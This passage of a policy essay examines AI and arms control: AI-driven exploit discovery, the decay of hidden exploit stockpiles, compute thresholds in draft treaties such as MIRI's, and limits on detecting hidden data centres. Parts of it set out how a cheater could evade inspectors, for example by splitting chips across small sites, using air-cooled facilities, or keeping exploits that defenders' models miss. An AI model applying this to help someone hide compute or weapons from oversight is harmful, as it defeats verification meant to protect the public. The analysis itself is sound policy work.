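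The smallest significant violation can be set only within a particular war plan. A general staff could work out that losing three networks, or a day of rail traffic, would change the result of the war. It could not safely put that threshold into a treaty, because the other side would then know exactly how much it had to attack. SALT II's negotiators could publish their ceilings without this risk. The threshold would also change whenever the defender added a backup.

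The 1970s standard therefore best fits a limit on the size of cyber forces, because a large expansion takes years and is hard to hide. Such a limit would mainly protect against a long campaign of cyber attacks. But in Ukraine, the long campaign had little military effect, and the attack that may have had a significant one was over before the invasion began.

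## How AI changes the value of a hidden exploit

A limit on the size of cyber forces works only while people do most of the work, and AI models have taken over much of the search for software flaws. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic is an American AI company that sells such models and uses them to look for flaws. A government with access to a model like this needs far fewer people to replace exploits that it has used, lost or surrendered. A treaty that counted stored exploits would therefore miss what matters, which is how fast the government can make new ones.

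### Stock and production

Suppose a state hides 100 exploits and makes no more. If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of the flaws a year, as in the RAND study, about 84 would remain undiscovered after three years (100 × 0.943³). If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, about 12 would remain (100 × 0.5³). The 50 per cent rate is an assumption, because nobody has published a measured rate for 2026.

Now let the state make r new exploits a year and lose a fraction d of those it already has. Then

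exploits next year = (1 − d) × exploits now + r

and the arsenal settles at r/d, where gains and losses balance. To keep 100 exploits, the state has to make about six a year if d is 5.7 per cent and 50 a year if d is 50 per cent.

A treaty that made these two states destroy all their exploits would affect them very differently. If both kept producing in secret at their old pace, the first would have only about 44 exploits after ten years, while the second would have 50 after one year and 75 after two. The treaty would set the first state back by more than a decade, but the second could break out almost at once.

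The fast producer is more exposed if it loses the means of production. Without its model, and at the assumed decay rate of 50 per cent a year, its 100 exploits would fall to about 12 in three years without anyone handing over or inspecting them. Nuclear weapons have a similar weakness because tritium, the radioactive gas in boosted bombs, decays by about 5.5 per cent a year. In the 1980s some American analysts proposed that the superpowers disarm gradually by no longer making tritium. Exploits would decay about nine times as fast, and this rapid decay is the best argument for limiting access to capable models instead of counting exploits.

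Rebuilding has also become cheap, at least for some kinds of exploit. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. That price excludes the cost of finding a new flaw, because Firefox's developers had already found these. Each exploit would also stop working on a computer as soon as its owner installed the update, so a state that wanted exploits for a war at some unknown date would have to keep buying new ones.

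### What defenders found in 2026

Most of the evidence about AI and software flaws comes from defenders, because they publish what they find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

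Microsoft's figures rose even faster. In October it patched more than 1,400 flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The company credited language models with finding so many. In November it patched another 1,093, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

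The number of flaws that attackers exploit has not grown as fast as the number published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* lists 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared between January and June. That was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in those months, down from 1.9 per cent a year before. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the overall rate. Talos, the threat-intelligence unit of the network company Cisco, found that published flaws had risen by 105 per cent in a year and additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws by 37 per cent, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

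For ordinary crime, AI may have mostly produced flaws nobody can use, but these figures can't show how large a state's arsenal is. They cover only the flaws that defenders chose to publish and those that attackers were caught using. An exploit that a government found in March and is saving for a war appears in neither count. Even 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, many more than the dozens of zero-days a year that Healey thought the American government was keeping in 2016.

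Google's researchers explain the rise in attacks differently. They counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They thought attackers might find it easier to have AI study the fixes software companies publish than to search for unknown flaws. If so, each fix Microsoft publishes briefly increases the risk to computers that don't yet have it installed.

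### Finding a flaw and fixing it

A hidden exploit keeps its value until the target installs a fix, and fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source software and lists them in a public ledger. At the start of November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

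The counts come from Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, who considers the results underwhelming. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in Garrity's count. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

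Some of the unfixed flaws may not be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports, rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. So probably fewer than 4,866 real flaws are waiting for a fix, but the backlog would be small only if the rate of false alarms were very high. Anthropic has found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total and says that human checking slows it down.

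A backlog like this is worth stealing. Several thousand reported but unfixed flaws, with notes on where each one is, would give a foreign intelligence agency a head start on building exploits, even if it had no flaw-finding model of its own. A treaty that counted each government's exploits would not cover this list, because the list belongs to a company that is trying to get the flaws fixed.

### How quickly hidden exploits lose their value

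The ledger offers a rough check on the assumed 50 per cent. The number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650 between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Duplicates now make up between a fifth and a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If all of them were rediscoveries and entries had waited six months on average, the rediscovery rate would be about 40 per cent a year.

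That figure is probably too high, since some duplicates may be flaws that maintainers already knew about or that Anthropic's models reported twice. It also comes from open-source software, which anyone can search. A flaw in the control system of a foreign air-defence radar may last much longer because few defenders have a copy to examine.

A single average rate can also mislead because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that half of the 100 hidden exploits use easy flaws, which defenders find at 90 per cent a year, and half use hard ones, which they find at 10 per cent. After one year 50 exploits are left, just as with a uniform rate of 50 per cent. After three years, though, about 36 are left instead of 12, and nearly all of them use hard flaws. A state could deliberately build such a stockpile by testing its exploits against the models that defenders use and keeping the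 ones those models miss. It will have more of these exploits if its own model is much better than the defenders' models.

For military significance, the question is how many exploits a planner needs for each target. Suppose a planner wants a 90 per cent chance that at least one way into a command network still works in three years. If each exploit has an 84 per cent chance of surviving, two are enough. If the chance is 12.5 per cent, the planner needs 18, because 1 − 0.875¹⁸ is about 0.91 and 17 would fall just short. So faster rediscovery raises the smallest hidden stock that matters, here by a factor of nine. AI may also make it easier to build a stock nine times as large, and nobody outside the agencies concerned can tell which effect is bigger. (The calculation also assumes that exploits fail independently, which is optimistic if one new model finds a whole family of flaws in the same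 week.)

An owner who expects to lose half its exploits within a year has a reason to use them early. It can do so without starting a war, by breaking into the target now, installing another way back in and letting the exploit expire. Volt Typhoon stayed inside American networks for years, and it would not have needed any particular flaw to stay secret that long. If hidden exploits stop working sooner, states may hold fewer of them and keep more access to their targets' networks. That is worse for the defender, because an intruder who already has access can do damage within minutes.

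Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also expects a plateau but thinks it is a long way off. He was writing at the end of what people were calling "Black October", after a run of critical flaws had strained incident response teams. If Talos is right, r will fall for everyone, and a state would do best to fill its arsenal before the easy flaws are gone. If developers add new flaws as quickly as AI removes old ones, exploit production could continue indefinitely.

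### How long exclusive access could matter

Limiting access to a model can only hold back states that have no other way to get an equally good one. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run or alter it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, was about as good as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

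Other measurements suggest that the lead is shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, after finding six to ten months for earlier models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 93 days behind on general tests in early December. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate before Moonshot published that model's weights.

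The gap looks wider on long tasks than on short ones. NIST, the American standards agency, describes tests in which models attacked a simulated company network along a 32-step path. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. These results bear on Smeets's argument that exploits are a small part of a cyber force, because models are also beginning to do some of the work that comes after the exploit.

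Moonshot then tried to limit the hacking ability of its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and the publicly released model kept the rest.

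Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend what open models can do in cyber operations, and it seems to have succeeded. By Moonshot's figures, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7 per cent. Attackers could use that model instead, so the cuts denied them very little. Holding back would delay the spread of a capability only if every developer near the front did it, and a single release would end the delay permanently because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

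Suppose that a government has a model nobody else can match and that open models catch up after six and a half months. The government needs three weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit, about the median in the RAND study. Once defenders have an equally good model, they take another three months to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix. An exploit for a flaw found on the first day of the lead would be usable for nearly nine months, or a little over five if the lead were only three months. Both periods are long enough for operations that take eight weeks to prepare, so halving the lead would reduce the number of operations but not prevent them.

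Those numbers make the timing condition hard to meet. The violator has a usable exploit within a month of getting the model. If the other side needs three months to discover the violation, one to decide and three to respond, its response arrives just after open models have eliminated the violator's lead. By then, its most useful response would be to search its own networks for whatever the violator had put there during those months.

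### What a limit on access would have to cover

Companies and governments already limit access to these models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The same month, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters. Both measures keep a capability from other people, whereas an arms control agreement would require governments to limit their own use, which none has offered to do.

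They would also have a legitimate reason to refuse. A defender checking its own software can run the same model on the same code as an attacker, and they differ only in whether they report the flaws they find. A general ban on flaw-finding models would therefore slow defenders too, and help preserve the hidden exploits it was meant to reduce. In the earlier example, the rate of rediscovery might fall from 50 per cent back towards 5.7 per cent. At 5.7 per cent, a state that had hidden 100 exploits before the ban would still have about 84 of them after three years.

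This suggests that agreements should limit exclusive access to such models rather than their use. If defenders on both sides had models as good as any attacker's, hidden exploits would keep losing value. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open weights, which let more organisations check their own software. But attackers get the models as well. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare, and the slow progress in Anthropic's ledger shows why that matters. Wide access favours defenders only where they install fixes faster than attackers can use the flaws. A large software company may manage this, but a small hospital or water utility is much less likely to.

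A treaty could also regulate what governments do with the flaws they find, for example by requiring them to report each one to the software's maintainers within 90 days. Inspectors could check this more easily with a method from Anthropic's ledger, which lists a hash, a short string of characters computed from the details, for every flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details come out, anyone can confirm that they match. Governments could publish dated hashes of the flaws they hold and show inspectors the details of a few chosen at random. Because inspecting an exploit destroys its value, this would limit the loss to the few that were inspected.

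Like any sampling from a list, this would miss anything a government left off the list. A government that meant to cheat would report the flaws that everyone's models could find and keep those only its own could find. To do that on a scale that mattered, it would need a model some months ahead of the defenders' models. It could steal such a model, take one over from a company under its control, or train one in secret.

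## How large a hidden AI training run would have to be

Training a leading AI model, even in secret, takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of computation. Computation is therefore AI's best candidate for a significant quantity, like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. The size of a training run (the process that turns data into a finished model) is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit on AI stated as an amount of computation or a number of chips.

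Like plutonium, the chips are expensive, and few factories can make them. But chips can be reused for further training runs, so counting them does not reveal how much computation a government has done. A hundred chips can do in a year the computation that a thousand do in about five weeks. A treaty that limits the size of training runs therefore also needs to limit how many chips anyone may keep outside the inspectors' view.

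### From chips to FLOP

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. One is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each achieves 40 per cent of that speed. In a day (86,400 seconds), one chip then does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.456 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

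and the length of a training run is

days = total FLOP / (number of chips × 3.456 × 10¹⁹)

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

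The run size in the last column roughly matches the largest runs of 2025. Barnett (2025) estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s were 10 to 100 times less than developers were using for leading models that year, which implies runs of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

These times assume training with 16-bit numbers. Many developers now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five. The H100-equivalent also has two definitions in use, one based on 16-bit speed and one on 8-bit speed, so treaty negotiators would have to choose between them.

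### The limits in draft treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the full text of a possible treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and they want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until somebody knows how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has these limits:

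- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s has to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they set the ban low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly below what developers were using to train models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues did not expect a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but they wanted a margin in case the methods improved.

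The figure of 10²² FLOP was chosen because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The limit of 16 chips is partly a compromise with what inspectors could find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cheater who stayed under the limit would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The limit on further training is easier to break in secret. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them. Nobody can recall the published models, so the draft tries to prevent large improvements to them. But 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in ten weeks on the faster assumptions. A government could download a strong model and break this limit with a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor. It might well gain more from that than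 from training a new model with ten times as much computation.

Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that include a figure. One bans training from 10²⁴ FLOP, one from 10²⁵ and two from 10²⁷, so the highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. The two thresholds for plutonium are also far apart, but they protect different balances. These four proposals all respond to much the same danger, and their thresholds differ because nobody knows how much compute it takes to create that danger.

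*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify rules on "large-scale" AI, which it defines as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months rather than by a fixed number of FLOP. On the assumptions used here, 2,000 chips running for 60 days, a modest example of large-scale use, do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is four times the smallest run that Scher and colleagues would ban, which is 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips could reach that threshold in a month without counting as large-scale.

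Baker and colleagues leave out smaller uses for two main reasons. Inspectors would have to intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and they would need more precise methods, because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors. Like SALT's limits on launchers, this choice partly reflects what inspectors can check. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether a leading model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous, and they leave it to others to determine whether a limit of any given size would achieve its purpose.

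### The smallest run that would matter

If two governments want to prevent each other from gaining a lead in finding and using software flaws, a secret model gives one of them a lead only if it can do something that the models both already have cannot. With the methods of 2025, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have produced a model weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which the cheater could have downloaded for free. The run would have broken the MIRI treaty without being militarily significant.

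To be militarily significant, a hidden training run would have had to use well over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The exact threshold is uncertain, but 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as much, is a reasonable guess for the amount needed to gain a clear lead.

The answer also depends on what the treaty permits, as Wiesner argued about missiles. If everyone may train with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a government that secretly uses 10²⁶ is still behind those that comply, but if the limit is 10²⁴, it uses 100 times as much compute as they may. Ten thousand hidden chips would have been unremarkable in the unrestricted competition of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, 174 times as many.

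Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligent model would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, so they need an absolute threshold, like the IAEA's, rather than one that depends on how far the cheater is ahead of its rivals. The IAEA could base its figure on the physics of a bomb and on bombs that already existed. There is no equivalent for superintelligence, so their threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is a precaution rather than an estimate.

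### Whether anyone could find the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how small a hidden data centre can be before each detection method stops working. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such a small building with that much cooling equipment would look unusual from above, because only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

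An operator can cool 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

The evidence for a detection threshold at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

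Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts is visible to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone. A government hiding a facility can also generate its own power.

Investigators can instead start from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

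That would still be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. To rule out even one such cluster, the count would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000. It would have to be more accurate still for newer chips, because Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so about 4,000 of them would provide the same computing capacity. The GB200 also uses roughly 40 per cent less power for that capacity, so 10 megawatts supports a larger training run than it used to. Inspectors who know who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was not trying to include smaller sites.

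Scher and colleagues similarly think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. All these estimates are too optimistic for the case that matters most, in which a government is trying to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

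For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Brown's double bind nearly works. Finishing within a year takes about 8,000 chips, which would need a facility close to the size that satellites can find, though 4,000 chips could finish in two years. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the double bind fails, because 1,000 chips can finish in a month and their cooling equipment may look like a hospital's air conditioning from above. With the methods of 2025, this failure would have been tolerable, since a run of that size gave little advantage.

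A cheater could also divide the chips among many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips have about as much capacity as one cluster of 1,000, and each would be within the MIRI treaty's limit on its own. The treaty forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

Training over ordinary internet links is slower because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but warns that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

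### How better methods shrink the run

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now. The computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, because developers find better training methods and better data. If the need falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs C FLOP today will cost

C / gᵗ

after t years. At a threefold gain a year, a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP will cost 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. The run that needed 10,000 chips for 289 days would then need about 123 chips for the same time. That is little more than one shipping container, far below anything that satellites can recognise.

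A treaty could lower its limits at the same rate, but the limit of 16 chips would soon have to fall to a single chip. The last column of this table gives the time this would take.

| Assumed gain per year | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁴ | Time for 16 chips to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 11 months |
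| 60 times | 1.1 years | 8 months |

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months). *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate using the price of running models. The price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better methods accounting for a factor of about 3.

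In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho raised his best guess to a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 study, the new estimate includes the training that developers do after a model's first long run. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training.

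The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. For each of several test scores, it tracks the least computation any model had needed to reach that score. The typical gain was 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the scores. Gains for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models had a large effect. The post's forecast for the following year was a gain of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

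This estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that others have already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because followers know the capability is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. A catch-up rate is the right one for a treaty meant to stop the spread of a capability that a few companies already have. But it probably exaggerates how fast the cost is falling for a government that wants a secret model better than any in existence.

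Small clusters may also benefit less from better methods than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds generally, a treaty that keeps training runs small also denies cheaters much of the benefit of better methods.

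That would strengthen the case for compute thresholds, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed ban's threshold. Ho also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

Efficiency gains can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery today would immediately reduce the number of chips needed for a 10,000-chip run to about 1,400. If a government made that discovery in secret, the other parties would not know that their threshold was out of date.

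### Research on eight chips

The MIRI treaty would slow these gains by banning research into better training methods. Much of that research needs so few chips that inspectors could not find it by looking for data centres. Barnett's 2025 paper examined 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each took to develop, based on the paper that introduced it. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

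Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that a cluster of eight H100-equivalents is more than most consumers own, but he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Such a cluster is half the size of the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored. In less than four days, it could do 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the amount behind a typical innovation in Barnett's study.

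METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a more recent example, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. One training method it produced, Muon, was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026 the organisers had also credited AI agents with four recent contributions, so a secret research group may need fewer people as well as few chips.

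Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power research needs. They come from published successes and leave out failed experiments, and some of the papers never tested their idea on a large model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so Scher expects researchers who want to push the frontier to need more chips and become easier to detect. On Barnett's trend, the number of chips needed for a typical innovation will rise to about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which is still only a tenth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

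A ban could still work by discouraging researchers, even if it didn't detect them all. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If each year's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to effort, then a tenth of the effort would turn a threefold annual gain into 3⁰·¹, or about 1.12. The compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would then take about 42 years to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 years if the original annual gain was tenfold. A compute threshold that lasted that long would be very useful. But the guess is informal, and it is about human researchers. A government that used AI systems for the research could keep up the effort with very few staff who might reveal it.

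### Reasoning at run time and training on another model's outputs

Training computation is also a poorer measure of what a model can do than it was a few years ago. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better the longer they work. This computation happens after training, so a limit on training runs does not cover it. One analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some tests, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer had been. According to another, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more into the later stages of training.

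The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts the later stages of training towards its limits, including the trial-and-error learning that teaches models to reason. It does not limit how long a finished model may run to produce an answer. It also lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous.

If a dangerous model existed, anyone with a copy could use it without a training run. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Getting the most out of such a model might still take many chips, if its tasks needed long reasoning or its owner wanted to run thousands of copies. Those chips could form a cluster large enough to find. So longer reasoning makes a hidden training run smaller but may make the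 hidden facility needed to run the model larger.

The other shortcut is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the training computation. If a modern developer could do as well, copying a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand chips could perform in less than three months. DistilBERT was a small model with narrow abilities, so the same saving may not be possible for modern models. A copy also does not usually surpass the original, so distillation is more useful to a government that is catching up than to one that wants to take the lead.

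The IAEA's significant quantity for uranium is smaller when most of the enrichment has already been done. The MIRI treaty similarly sets a lower limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. Negotiators could add another low limit for runs that use a stronger model's outputs. An inspector with access to the training data at a declared site could check which limit applied, but could not do this for a hidden site.

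These changes would require repeated revisions to the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the consent of both the United States and China. To help them decide, inspectors would test models from the approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to measure how much capability a given amount of computation now produced. But because approved runs may use only methods on the treaty's list, the tests would miss any better method that a government had developed in secret, which is the kind most likely to make a small hidden run significant.

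## Whether the limit could be set by what a model can do

A limit on computation controls powerful models only if developers need a lot of computation to make them. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. A treaty that banned only training runs above that level would have allowed most of these models.

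Negotiators could instead set a capability threshold, a limit on what a model can do, measured by tests. Better training methods would not loosen such a limit, because a model with the forbidden ability would break the treaty however little its training cost. But negotiators would have to decide what to measure, and how large a secret model's lead must be to change a military balance. Developers have worked hard on measurement because they want to know when their own models become dangerous. Testing models cannot settle how large a lead matters, because that depends on how wars and weapons work.

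### Exams and simulated attacks

The simplest capability threshold would be a score on a published exam, but it would quickly become outdated. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Negotiators at the time might have thought 80 per cent a safe ceiling. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, so a treaty with an 80 per cent ceiling would now forbid every leading model. The test also could no longer show which of them was ahead, because their scores are close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest score a model could legitimately get at about 93 per cent, since around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

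A threshold tied to a particular harm might last longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test this, a developer can have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it. If 5 in 100 succeed without the model and 20 in 100 with it, the model has made success four times as likely.

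A military version might count how many working exploits a team of ten could produce in a month with the model's help. That rate determines how fast a cyber arsenal can grow. But the test would also show each government which of the other's attacks AI helped most, so both would have a reason to refuse it.

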